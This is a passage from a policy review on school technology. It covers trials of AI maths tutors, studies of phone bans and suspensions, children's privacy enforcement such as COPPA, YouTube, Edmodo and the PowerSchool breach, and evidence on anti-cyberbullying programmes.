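| Rori chat tutor, Ghana | Two sessions a week at school | About 0.36 |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | In pairs, in two teacher-planned lessons a week | 0.26 after eight weeks |
| Khan Academy with AI tutor, Tennessee | Alone, in daily remedial sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year |

The differences between these figures don't measure how good the products are, partly because the trials used different tests. A tutor will also add more where pupils have less help already. The pupils in Tennessee had remedial teaching and often other software, while schools in Sierra Leone are short of qualified teachers.

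But the Tennessee trial changes the older lesson. Peru's laptops failed at an early step because teachers hardly used them in class. Hamilton County solved that problem by putting the software into a compulsory session with an adult in the room, and pupils practised about 30 minutes a week more than they otherwise would have. They did not ask the tutor for help, however, and a school can't timetable that as easily as practice.

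In Sierra Leone, teachers planned conversations with Gemini as part of the lesson. They supplied the first questions, and pupils talked to it in pairs. More than 97% of messages were on topic, and 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. The teachers' planning may be the most useful difference between the trials, though nobody has compared the two approaches in the same schools.

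Making an AI tutor easier to open does not seem to be enough to get pupils to use it more. In January 2026 Khan Academy set its tutor, Khanmigo, to open automatically beside each exercise, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. The news site LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, which pupils used for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Schools had expected two half-hour sessions.

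More use does not always improve learning, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style hints did not lower exam scores.

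## Did banning phones in school reduce harm?

Government bans on phones in school reduced phone use there, often by a lot. But in the largest American studies, test scores rose by a tiny amount or not at all. Researchers disagree about whether bans reduce distress and bullying, and two of these studies found that suspensions rose in the first year.

Since 2023, at least 40 US states and the District of Columbia have banned or restricted phones during the school day (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*).

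### What counts as a ban

Some schools have a phone policy but let each teacher decide whether to apply it. Under a "no-show" rule, pupils keep their phones in a bag or pocket and may not take them out. Stricter schools make pupils leave phones in a locker or hand them in at the door, and a few forbid phones on campus. Some schools have pupils carry their phones in a pouch that stays locked until they touch it to a magnetic base on the way out.

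In February 2026, Allcott and colleagues, who ran the national study of pouches, worked with Gallup to survey about 1,200 American middle and high school students about their schools' phone rules. Of these students, 49% had a no-show rule (phones kept out of sight), 16% had to use lockers and 8% had pouches. Overall, 39% had to keep their phones away all day, 48% could use them at lunch or between classes, and 13% reported no restriction.

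Schools with the same written rule can differ greatly in how much pupils use their phones, and a study can detect an effect only if the schools it compares differ in practice. In the pouch study, teachers reported that personal phone use in class fell by 25 percentage points in schools without pouches, about half the fall in schools that adopted them. Some of the schools without pouches had tightened their own rules.

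### Early studies in England and Norway

The study that made phone bans popular with policymakers used English data from 2001 to 2013. For *Ill Communication*, Beland and Murphy (2016) asked schools in four cities when they had banned phones and linked the answers to exam records. The study covered 91 schools, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Mobile Phone Bans Lead to Rise in Student Test Scores*. The bans required pupils to leave phones at home or hand them in at the start of the day. Scores in high-stakes exams rose by about 0.07 standard deviations after a ban, and the lowest achievers gained most.

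That is a respectable gain on Kraft's scale, but schools chose when to ban phones, and a head teacher who bans them may also tighten discipline in other ways that year. FORRT's *Ill Communication*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a Swedish team repeated the study, found no effect and could rule out even small gains. Also, many pupils' phones in the early 2000s could do little more than call and text.

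Norway had no national rule on phones in schools, so its middle schools (grades 8 to 10) introduced bans at different times. *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) linked a survey of the schools' phone policies to national records of grades and health care. After a ban, girls had fewer consultations for psychological symptoms and illnesses. Their grades improved, and they were more likely to go on to an academic high school. Bullying fell among both girls and boys. Abrahamsson published the study in the *Journal of Human Resources* in March 2026.

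The health finding is stronger than most in this field because it comes from medical records rather than pupils' own reports of how they felt, though those records miss anyone who never sought help. The academic gains were largest where schools barred phones or collected them before class, according to Mind Matters (2024), a technology news site, and girls from poorer families benefited most. Stricter bans should do more if phones were the cause. But the Norwegian schools, like the English ones, chose their own bans, and the study relies on school leaders' later recollections of when those bans began.

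### Florida's suspensions

In 2023 Florida became the first US state to pass a statewide phone ban, which covers only lessons. One of the country's ten largest school districts went further and made pupils keep phones silent and in their bags all day, including at lunch. Staff could confiscate a phone until the end of the day, and schools could suspend pupils who broke the rule. The district waited about a month before punishing anyone.

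*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) studies a district-wide ban, so there were no schools without a ban to compare. It instead compares the third of schools where pupils had used phones most before the ban with the third where they had used them least, on the reasoning that a ban changes more where use was heavy. It measures pupils' use as the number of phone location signals on school days minus the number on days when only staff came in. The comparison probably understates the ban's effect, since the ban applied to both groups.

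Pupils' phone activity dropped to about a third of its previous level within two months. Suspensions more than doubled in the month after punishments began, compared with the month before, and were 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. The comparison between schools shows a smaller effect over the first year, with suspensions rising by 12% and in-school suspensions, which keep a pupil at school but out of lessons, rising by about 20%. In-school suspensions rose by about 30% among Black pupils but did not change significantly among White and Hispanic pupils.

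The increase had mostly disappeared by the second year, though out-of-school suspensions stayed higher in middle and high schools. Figlio described "a rocky start" to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. The site noted that the records don't show whether pupils got warnings first.

The academic gains came mainly in the second year. Scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points (about 0.02 standard deviations) more in schools with heavy phone use than in the others, and by 1.1 points (about 0.03 standard deviations) more on the spring exams, which matter most to schools and pupils. Unexcused absences fell by 5% to 10%, which might account for nearly half of the score gains in middle and high schools.

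The same law required districts to block social media on school networks and to teach older pupils about its effects. Some of the gain may come from those measures, if they also had a larger effect in schools where pupils used phones heavily. Because Florida introduced its test in 2022–23, there was only one year of scores from before the ban.

### The national results of 2026

Allcott and colleagues ruled out an average test-score gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations from phone pouches in the first three years. High school maths scores rose slightly, but middle school scores fell by about half as much. The researchers suggest that younger pupils may find other ways to disrupt a class when they lose their phones. Phone use also fell less in middle schools, so those schools may have gone to the trouble of enforcing a new rule for less benefit.

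*Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, November 2026) reported a slightly better result. It followed 3.3 million pupils in 4,600 schools over five school years and measured how much each pupil's score rose between fall and spring. Growth was about 0.01 standard deviations a year faster in schools that adopted pouches. The gain was no larger for pupils who started the year behind. But fewer pupils at any level had a large drop in reading scores, which might mean that pouches help the minority whom phones distract most.

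The two studies' estimates for a single year hardly differ. Barshay gives the combined figure from Burland and colleagues as 0.0087 standard deviations, just above the 0.008 that Allcott and colleagues treat as their upper limit. The studies differ mainly on whether the gains add up over several years. Burland and colleagues found that faster growth continued after the first year. If that lasted from grade 6 to grade 12, a pupil would finish about 0.06 standard deviations ahead. Allcott and colleagues found no such build-up, and scores in their data fell slightly after the first year, by an amount that could be chance. Burland and colleagues measured growth only within each school year, so some of the gain they found may fade over the summer.

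The Harvard team described its result as one to two extra weeks of learning a year. The University of Texas described the gain in England, which was about eight times as large in standard deviations, as worth five extra school days. These conversions can't both be right, so standard deviations are a better basis for comparison than school time, though the tests differed, so even that comparison needs caution.

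Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard researchers, told Barshay that a $25 pouch offers better "bang for the buck" than tutoring, which can cost thousands of dollars per pupil. Intensive tutoring that gains 0.3 standard deviations for $3,000 works out to 0.01 per $100, compared with about 0.035 for the pouch. But the maths software that Oreopoulos and Low tested in Tennessee gained at least 0.06 for $15, more than ten times as much per dollar as the pouch. None of these prices includes staff time spent running the programme or enforcing the rule.

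The Harvard press release from the Center for Education Policy Research, *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year*, went further and suggested that phone use in school may explain half of the fall in American eighth graders' scores since 2013. The gain from pouches is about half the size of the yearly decline, but that doesn't show that phones caused the decline. The full report mentions other possible causes, including educational software and weaker school accountability. It also found gains of 0.015 to 0.019 in states that passed bans for 2025–26, but the researchers are cautious about those figures because scores in those states and the comparison states were already moving differently.

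### Well-being and phone use at home

The University of Birmingham's SMART Schools study surveyed 1,227 pupils in 30 English secondary schools, of which 20 banned phones all day and 10 allowed them at breaks or in certain areas (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*). Pupils in the stricter schools had no better mental well-being and did not use phones or social media less overall, according to the university's *School bans alone not enough to tackle negative impacts*.

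*Flaws in a Recent Lancet Study on Phone Use in Schools*, from After Babel, a newsletter that campaigns for phone-free schools, objects that the two groups of schools had policies that were too similar and that the measures of screen time and academic performance were poor. The first objection is largely right. If the schools with looser policies already kept phones out of lessons, the study mostly tests whether banning them at break and lunch helps. The study also looked at each school only once, so it can't show what changed when a ban began. Goodyear and colleagues, who conducted the study, claim only that the evidence doesn't support these policies "in their current form".

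The finding on overall use still suggests that pupils make up the lost time after school. They may have little to make up. In an American survey, teenagers under all-day bans estimated that they used devices for 1.3 hours of the school day, against 1.6 hours for those who could use phones outside lessons, according to Chalkbeat's *Students are more likely to support this type of school cellphone ban* (2026). A pupil could make up that 18-minute difference after school, and a school rule can't prevent any harm that comes from using social media at night.

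Allcott and colleagues found an early fall in well-being, mostly from schools that adopted pouches in 2025, and a later rise from schools that adopted them in 2023, where well-being had changed little in the first year. These results therefore don't show that schools go through a difficult adjustment and then benefit. Nobody yet knows whether the 2025 schools will recover.

| Study | Ban | Test scores or grades | Other outcomes |
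|---|---|---|---|
| Beland and Murphy, England | Phones left at home or handed in | Up 0.07 standard deviations | Not the study's focus |
| Abrahamsson, Norway | Schools' own bans, some stricter than others | Girls' grades up | Fewer psychological consultations among girls, less bullying |
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | Phones in bags all day | Up about 0.02 in the second year | Suspensions up 12% in the first year, fewer unexcused absences |
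| Goodyear and colleagues, England | All-day bans compared with use at breaks | No difference | No difference in well-being or total phone use |
| Allcott and colleagues, US | Locked pouches | No average gain above 0.008 | Suspensions up about 16% in the first year, no change in expected online bullying |
| Burland and colleagues, US | Locked pouches | Growth up about 0.01 a year | Fewer large falls in reading |

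Strictness explains some of these differences. The English gains came from schools that kept phones out of pupils' hands entirely, while SMART Schools compared two fairly similar rules. But strictness doesn't explain why pouches, among the strictest methods, did so little for American scores. Perhaps American pupils could turn to their school laptops instead, or perhaps the older studies overstated the effect, as small studies of schools that chose their own policies often do.

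The bullying results are hard to compare because Abrahamsson studied bullying in general, whereas Allcott and colleagues used a question about how likely a schoolmate was to bully the pupil online. Time since the ban doesn't explain much of the difference between the studies either. Florida's gains took a year to appear, but among the American schools that used phone pouches, scores fell slightly at those that adopted them earliest.

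### What pupils still do during school hours

In November 2026 the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, published a survey of American high school students. Just over three-quarters reported misusing technology during school hours, according to *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours* (Modan, 2026). *Cell Phone Ban in Schools and AI Cheating* (Davis, 2026) reports that one in three students at schools with a full phone ban still used social media daily. This presumably means at school, since far more than a third of teenagers use it at home. One in four students had used AI on a test.

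Fordham's report suggests that schools need stricter bans on phones and other personal devices. Its survey shows that misuse is common, but not how much the bans reduced it, because there are no answers from the same schools before their bans. The survey also covered technology in general, so a student watching videos on a school laptop would count as misusing technology, and a stricter phone rule would not stop that.

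Rules that depend on daily enforcement may also weaken over time. Brookings' *A year later what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* describes a national survey in which teenagers' reported phone use in school rose between October 2025 and May 2026, despite the restrictions. In the schools with pouches that Allcott and colleagues studied, the drop in phone activity grew over three years. Locking phones away may stay effective longer than a rule teachers have to enforce every lesson, though no one has compared the two directly over time.

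Teachers have noticed pupils moving to other screens. In a survey of more than 68,000 teachers, many reported more face-to-face conversation among pupils, but laptops emerged as the next problem (Youth Policy Lab, *First-of-its-kind national educator survey reveals both promise and peril*, 2026). Prinstein and Evans's research review, *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (2026), found no published study of a phone ban that also systematically limited entertainment on school devices. Locking phones in pouches does not stop pupils from using a chatbot on a school laptop. Prinstein and Evans recommend that districts also block social media, games and general-purpose AI on school devices. Districts that do so would need to avoid the overblocking that web filters cause.

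### Who benefits, and who gets punished

Unlike a web filter, a phone ban lets staff see whether pupils are following it, which makes it good at reducing phone use in class. It has less effect on learning because a pupil without a phone can still daydream, talk or open another screen. The best case for a ban may therefore be that it makes classrooms easier to run. In schools that adopted pouches, the share of teachers satisfied with the phone policy rose from 26% to 75%. Pupils may also benefit when their classmates are less distracted. Prinstein and Evans report that off-task screen use is associated with worse performance among pupils sitting nearby.

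Teachers may see wider benefits than the data support. In an Education Week (2026) survey of 596 teachers and school and district leaders, about two-thirds said phone restrictions had improved learning, behaviour, engagement and mental health. Teachers can easily notice better order in class, but they can't detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations in learning by watching their classes.

American schools also restrict phones most in the grades where phones matter least. GovTech reports that about nine in ten elementary schools in one national survey had all-day bans, compared with about half of high schools. Yet 72% of high school teachers call phone distraction a major problem, compared with 33% of middle school teachers. Figlio and Özek found no significant gain in test scores among elementary pupils.

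Banning phones led to more suspensions, though the increase seems to be mostly temporary. Middle and high schools in the Florida district averaged 217 suspensions a month for every 10,000 pupils, so a 15% rise would mean about three more a month in a school of 1,000. Suspended pupils miss lessons, which is the harm the ban was meant to prevent. In Florida, the additional suspensions fell mainly on Black students, but their scores on the second-year spring exams rose by 1.2 percentile points, about as much as everyone else's.

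Suspensions rose in the Florida district despite the month without punishments. A school could instead confiscate phones until the end of the day as the usual penalty and suspend only pupils who do something worse than use a phone. It also needs to exempt pupils who use a phone to manage a medical condition, as the Florida district did for those with medical records. Prinstein and Evans want states to publish annual figures on disciplinary actions taken under phone bans, broken down by race, gender and disability. The Florida figures are available only because one anonymous district gave researchers its records.

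## Did rules aimed at companies change products for children?

Rules that bind companies have changed products that millions of children use, in one case worldwide on a single day. Researchers have counted changed settings, missing videos and lost views, but no study cited here has shown that children were harmed less. Many companies responded by banning young children on paper, and many parents then helped their children get around the ban.

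### The American privacy rules

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial websites and apps that target children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Operators must tell parents what they collect and then get verifiable parental consent, for example through a credit card payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, writes the detailed rule and enforces it.

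In 2013 the FTC extended COPPA's definition of personal information to identifiers, such as cookies, that let a company recognise the same device over time. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, argue that COPPA now works as a near-ban on personalised advertising in free services for children, because companies rarely earn back the cost of verifying a parent's consent.

A school can consent to data collection in the parents' place, so teachers don't have to collect a form for every child and every app. The company must first tell the school what data it collects and how it will use that data, and the school can agree only to educational uses. A company that wants to use the data for advertising has to ask the parents directly.

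The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) lets parents see the records that schools keep on their children and generally requires schools to get written consent before disclosing them. One exception lets a school share records with a company that does work the school's staff would otherwise do, provided the school controls how the company uses them. Software suppliers can therefore receive pupils' records without a parent's consent. FERPA is a condition of federal funding, so its main penalty falls on the school, even if the company mishandled the data.

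The FTC published a revised COPPA rule in April 2025. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), it widens the definition of personal information again and sets stricter rules for how long companies keep children's data and how they secure it. Companies had to comply by April 22, 2026, and the rule is now in full effect (Dupree and Bates, *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026).

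The revision left out school technology. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, reports that the FTC wanted to see how the Department of Education would amend FERPA first. In the meantime, the FTC is enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

### YouTube after its settlement

In September 2019 the FTC accused YouTube of tracking viewers of children's channels and showing them personalised advertisements without their parents' consent. YouTube described itself as a site for a general audience, but the FTC pointed to the company's claims to advertisers about its popularity with children. YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, paid $170 million. From January 1, 2020, anyone who uploaded a video had to say whether it was made for kids. YouTube switched off personalised advertisements, comments, notifications and several other features on made-for-kids videos worldwide.

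Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They used the same method as the phone-pouch study, comparing children's channels with channels not aimed at children. Children's channels released 18% fewer videos than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by 20%.

The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that quality fell too. The share of original material on children's channels dropped by 9%, because some creators recycled old footage into compilations. Together with the fall in output, that implies about a quarter less original material. Viewers' ratings dropped by 9%, and creators wrote their own captions, which can help children learn to read, 28% less often. Educational channels cut back about as much as the others.

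The effect on children's total viewing was probably smaller than 20%, because that figure is an average across channels. Views fell 36% for the smallest quarter of children's channels but hardly changed for the largest, which attract most of the audience. Without personal data, YouTube presumably found it harder to match children with obscure videos they might like, so more of them watched the same few big channels.

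The study has other limits. The pandemic began two months after the change and may have affected children's channels differently from others. Advertisers who left children's videos may have moved to other channels, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. YouTube changed its advertising and other features on the same day, so the researchers can't say which change mattered more.

The study also can't show whether children were better or worse off. Johnson and colleagues did not try to value the privacy that children gained, and they don't know what children did instead of watching. Some may have played outside, while others may have opened a worse app. The settlement reduced the tracking it targeted, but nobody has measured whether or how much that tracking had been harming children.

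YouTube uses software to detect children's content, but it also requires creators to label their own videos, and the FTC warned that a wrong label could cost them up to $42,530 per video. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argued that Google, which owns YouTube, had designed its response so that independent creators bore the consequences of Google's violation. Disney later agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had mislabelled children's videos, allowing the collection of children's data to continue, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*.

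### The British design code

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code took effect in 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, wrote it for online services that children under 18 are likely to use. COPPA relies mainly on parental consent, whereas the code sets rules for product design, above all that children get high-privacy settings by default.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) reports 128 changes to protect children's privacy or safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap publicly announced between 2017 and early 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, the most in any year. Sixty-three of the 128 changed a default or built in a protection that a child or parent did not have to switch on, and 25 of those came in 2021. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private for users under 16. Beginning that year,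 all four companies also phased out advertising targeted at children based on their online profiles.

The timing is the best evidence that the code caused these changes. Only five of the announcements mentioned any law, and none of the five named the code. That is weak evidence against the code's influence, since companies have little reason to credit a regulator, but they were also under pressure from other governments and the press. The study did not compare them with companies the code didn't cover. It also counts a minor new feature the same as making every teenager's account private, and it misses any change a company did not announce. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed, and eight replied.

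Wood is also a former deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code. The report came from a research centre that the London School of Economics (LSE) runs jointly with the 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity that supports such regulation. The report links to each announcement, so anyone can check the count, but its conclusion that regulation drove the changes warrants more caution. Wood did not measure whether children were safer, and called for research on whether children evade the protections by opening adult accounts.

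A follow-up two years later was less encouraging. It recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, the most common kind of change had shifted from defaults to tools, such as parental controls, while defaults were still the most common on the other platforms. Posos Devrani (2026) notes in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* that a parent has to find, understand and activate a tool. A default protects children even if their parents have never heard of it. Posos Devrani also suggests that the four companies may have already changed the most obvious defaults. The follow-up found significant evidence that risks to children persisted despite all these measures, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital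 lives* (2026).

### Edmodo and the limits of a fine

American teachers used Edmodo, a platform with a free basic version, to run online classes and share materials. The FTC (2023) alleged that Edmodo had collected pupils' names, email addresses, birth dates and phone numbers, along with identifiers it used to show them advertisements. A school's consent could not cover the advertising, because advertising isn't an educational purpose. Edmodo also kept the data indefinitely until at least 2020.

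Edmodo left COPPA compliance to schools without telling them how to do it. Teachers could sign up for the free version without opening the linked terms of service. The terms wrongly stated that teachers and their schools were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA. The FTC called this an unfair business practice, the first time it had made that claim about a company's dealings with schools.

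The order bars Edmodo from using pupils' data for advertising, from demanding more data than an activity needs and from using schools as go-betweens to get parents' consent. Edmodo must also delete any algorithms it built with unlawfully collected data. The FTC suspended the $6 million penalty because Edmodo could not pay. The company had already stopped operating in the United States during the investigation, so the order changed no product that American pupils were still using. It may have served as a warning to other companies, but nobody seems to have checked whether they changed their practices.

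### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool stores records for about 18,000 school districts and schools. In December 2024, a data breach exposed information about 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, according to The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers*. The breach affected about 6,500 of the company's customers. Dataconomy reports that Texas alleges PowerSchool lacked basic protections such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

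Consent rules could not have prevented the PowerSchool breach, because consent from parents or schools does not make a database harder to break into. COPPA required reasonable security for the data of children under 13, but regulators tend to find out whether security was reasonable only after a breach. FERPA relies on schools to control their suppliers, but few districts have staff who could inspect PowerSchool's systems.

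The response has been slow and scattered. A class action against PowerSchool was still pending in 2026, according to K-12 Dive. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) agreed to drop its complaints in return for security commitments that the company had to meet by March 2026. These commitments may improve security, but they came after the data had leaked.

The FTC took more than four years to finalise an order over an earlier breach at Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools. Between December 2021 and January 2022, hackers used a former employee's login to reach the data of 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that a contractor had warned the company about security flaws almost two years before the breach. It finalised the order in June 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). Illuminate must delete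 data it does not need and run a proper security programme. The order will last ten years instead of the usual twenty, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*.

California, Connecticut and New York settled with Illuminate for $5.1 million in November 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) reports that this was the first time California or Connecticut had enforced its student privacy law. California's law had been in force since 2016.

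Breaches have continued since the revised COPPA rule took full effect. Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026), in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*, reported in October that hackers had stolen data on millions of current and former California pupils from ETS, the state's testing contractor. Kovacs (2026), in *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*, describes an August breach that exposed data on school staff and students. The new security requirements are too recent for these cases to show that they failed. The requirement to delete old data is probably the most useful part of the revision for schools, because hackers can't steal records that a company no longer has.

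### Children who are 13 on paper

COPPA did change some sites built for children. A Center for Media Education study, carried out a year after the law passed, found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children, according to *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011). Sites for a general audience can instead avoid COPPA's duties by forbidding users under 13 in their terms and asking for a birth date at sign-up, which lets them say they don't know of any younger users.

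In July 2011 boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook did not allow anyone under 13, but 19% of the parents of 10-year-olds said their child had an account, as did 32% of the parents of 11-year-olds and 55% of the parents of 12-year-olds. Among parents who knew their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped create the account.

Of the parents who had helped an underage child join Facebook, 90% said that it had a minimum age. But many misunderstood the rule's purpose. About a third of the parents who knew of a minimum age thought it was only a recommendation, and when boyd and colleagues asked why it existed, parents talked about adult content and maturity. Only two mentioned privacy. The law was meant to give parents control over their children's data, but they treated it much like a film rating and overruled it.

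The survey covers one site at one time, and its sample came from an online panel that people had chosen to join. It can't prove that COPPA caused Facebook's age limit, since the company might have kept young children out anyway. But it does show that the limit failed to keep them out, and that the children who got in lost the protection the law was meant to give them. The false age also stays with the account, so a 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will count as an adult at 15 and lose the private account that British teenagers get by default.

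Fifteen years later the problem remains. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a US government case (Stimson, *TikTok agrees to pay $400 million to settle Justice Department children's privacy*, 2026). The government had accused it of letting children under 13 bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection (MediaPost, *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M*, 2026). A month later a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company, so the final terms may change (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*, 2026).

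Stronger age checks have not solved it either. Britain's Online Safety Act has required many services to check ages since July 2025. Posos Devrani cites an early survey by Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, in which about a third of children said they had got round a check and more than a quarter of parents said they had let their child do so.

### Is it better to bind the maker than the school?

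Supporters of product rules point out that one change by a company reaches every school. YouTube turned off personalised advertising on children's videos worldwide in a day, while the lawsuit over Camdenton's web filter changed the settings in one district. This is the strongest part of their case, and the British evidence supports it, since four companies could change the default settings for a large share of the world's teenagers. But depending on a few companies also makes failures bigger, as when one weakness at PowerSchool exposed pupils' data in thousands of districts.

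Supporters also say that the maker knows its product better than a school does. Edmodo knew which data it collected and how it used them, while a teacher setting up a free class account had no practical way to find out. But schools know how old their pupils are and general websites often don't, so rules that depend on a child's age should work better for products that pupils reach through a school account than for those they join at home.

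The third argument is that a regulator can fine a company, but the fines seem either too small to deter the company or too large for it to pay. Alphabet's $170 million was about 0.1% of its revenue that year, while $6 million was more than Edmodo could pay. By contrast, the fear of losing E-Rate money has made many schools overblock. A modest penalty that a district takes seriously can change its behaviour more than a large one that a company can absorb. In 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, Leanda Barrington-Leach, the charity's executive director, says that the law has "limited impact without robust enforcement". The FTC has promised more enforcement under the revised COPPA rule, and Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* quotes a commissioner who called the agency "willing and eager" to enforce the new obligations.

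Critics of product rules object that age checks burden adults, because a site that must identify children has to check everyone. Of the 70 platforms in the 2026 follow-up, 46 used at least one method of checking age. The most common was software that estimates age from a person's face, followed by photo ID and credit cards. Adults with neither a photo ID nor a credit card may lose access if the software misjudges their age, and everyone else has to hand over more sensitive data under rules meant to protect privacy. Another 11 platforms relied only on the age users gave, which is no burden to adults but stops hardly anyone. The FTC is encouraging companies to adopt age-verification technology, so more adults will probably face these checks.

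Critics also object that children lose services. The evidence for this is good, since children's channels on YouTube made fewer and poorer videos, and general websites shut out under-13s instead of building something suitable for them. How much this matters depends on what children lost, as accurate captions for deaf children are a more serious loss than compilations of recycled cartoons.

Rules that require the same protection for every user avoid most of these problems. If no one's school records can be used for advertising, and every supplier has to delete old data, nobody needs to prove their age and no child can lose the protection by lying about it. Such rules can still reduce the money available for free services, as they did on YouTube. Schools are better able than parents to make up for that loss, because a district can buy a product without advertising and write the deletion date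 into the contract.

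## When did guidance and training change practice, and when did they produce only paperwork?

Anti-cyberbullying programmes have reduced cyberbullying slightly, and they seem to work better when they last at least five hours. Shorter internet safety lessons have mostly taught pupils vocabulary. Rules requiring schools to write a policy have mostly produced only the document, because officials checked it and rarely looked at what happened to children.

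### Advice, standards and a duty to teach

The US Department of Education publishes a national technology plan, most recently in 2024, with advice on access to devices, lesson design and pupils' use of technology, but districts don't have to follow it. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, advises governments worldwide. Its 2023 report on technology in education urged them to put pupils' needs before the technology. UNESCO also reported that in a survey covering 17 US states, only 11% of teachers and administrators had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product.

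England's guidance has more force. Schools must take account of the government's safeguarding guidance, which expects them to filter and monitor internet use. Under government standards published in 2023, schools should name the staff responsible, review their systems at least once a year and block harmful content without unreasonably affecting teaching. The last standard gives English schools a reason to worry about overblocking, and CIPA has no equivalent. But a school can review its systems every year without finding out whether they reduce the amount of harmful material pupils see.

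CIPA includes a duty to teach, which Congress added in 2008. According to the FCC's *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), a proposal to revise the E-Rate rules, schools must educate pupils about appropriate online behaviour and warn them about cyberbullying. Libraries have no such duty. The law sets no minimum number of hours, so a single assembly might satisfy it.

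### Managed and locked-down internet in English schools

In 2009 Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, visited 35 schools to see how they taught pupils to use the internet safely. Thirteen had "locked down" systems, in which staff had to unblock almost every site before a pupil could use it. Schools with "managed" systems blocked fewer sites and expected pupils to take more responsibility.

Ofsted's *The safe use of new technologies* (2010) reports that all five schools its inspectors judged outstanding for online safety used managed systems. The inspectors thought the locked-down schools kept pupils safe on site but left them more vulnerable overall, because pupils had too little practice in judging risks. Ofsted compared these pupils to children who always hold a parent's hand to cross the road and may never learn to cross alone.

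The best schools taught specific habits. In one area, pupils learned to ask who had written a page and what they should not reveal about themselves on it. Three primary schools gave pupils a cartoon character to cover the screen if they came across something unsuitable, so they could stop looking and tell an adult.

The headline of Ofsted's press release, *Students safest using the internet when they are trusted to manage their own risk*, goes further than the evidence. Inspectors spent one day in each school and did not measure harm. They may have counted openness as part of good provision, which would make the result partly circular. Schools with confident, well-organised staff may also be more willing to allow wider internet access. If the type of system made no difference, all five outstanding schools would still fall among the 22 that were not locked down about one time in 12 by chance.

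The argument for teaching pupils to manage risk is still plausible, since a school filter does not cover their phones. Most of the incidents that staff and pupils described to inspectors involved instant messaging, and pupils at one secondary school said most of the incidents they knew about had started outside school.

Staff training was the weakest area Ofsted saw. It needed improvement in 21 of the 35 schools, and nine schools trained staff only after a specific concern. Sessions often covered how to comply with procedures but not how to teach pupils to stay safe. Staff in 26 schools said training had helped make pupils safer, but few could offer more than anecdotes about bullying.

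### Programmes against cyberbullying

The best evidence that teaching can reduce online harm comes from cyberbullying programmes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020) combined studies that compared pupils in a school programme with similar pupils outside it. On average, the programmes reduced cyberbullying by 0.19 standard deviations (44 studies) and victimisation by 0.13 (39 studies).

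*School-Based Intervention on Cyberbullying-Related Outcomes* (Shi, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only randomised trials and found 44, with 65,707 participants in 15 countries. According to an online summary of the review, the reductions were 0.15 for bullying others and 0.11 for being a victim. Programmes of at least five hours worked better, but pupils' broader well-being did not measurably improve.

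If 15 of every 100 pupils would normally experience cyberbullying in a year, an effect of 0.13 would reduce that to about 12. The reduction is worthwhile, but most of those pupils would still be cyberbullied.

The true effect could be smaller. Shi and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low, and followed pupils for no more than six months. Studies of bullying usually rely on pupils' own reports, and pupils who have just had ten lessons against cyberbullying may be less willing to admit to it. The results also look weaker in the United States. In Polanin and colleagues' review, the 14 American studies showed an average reduction of 0.11, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.22 elsewhere.

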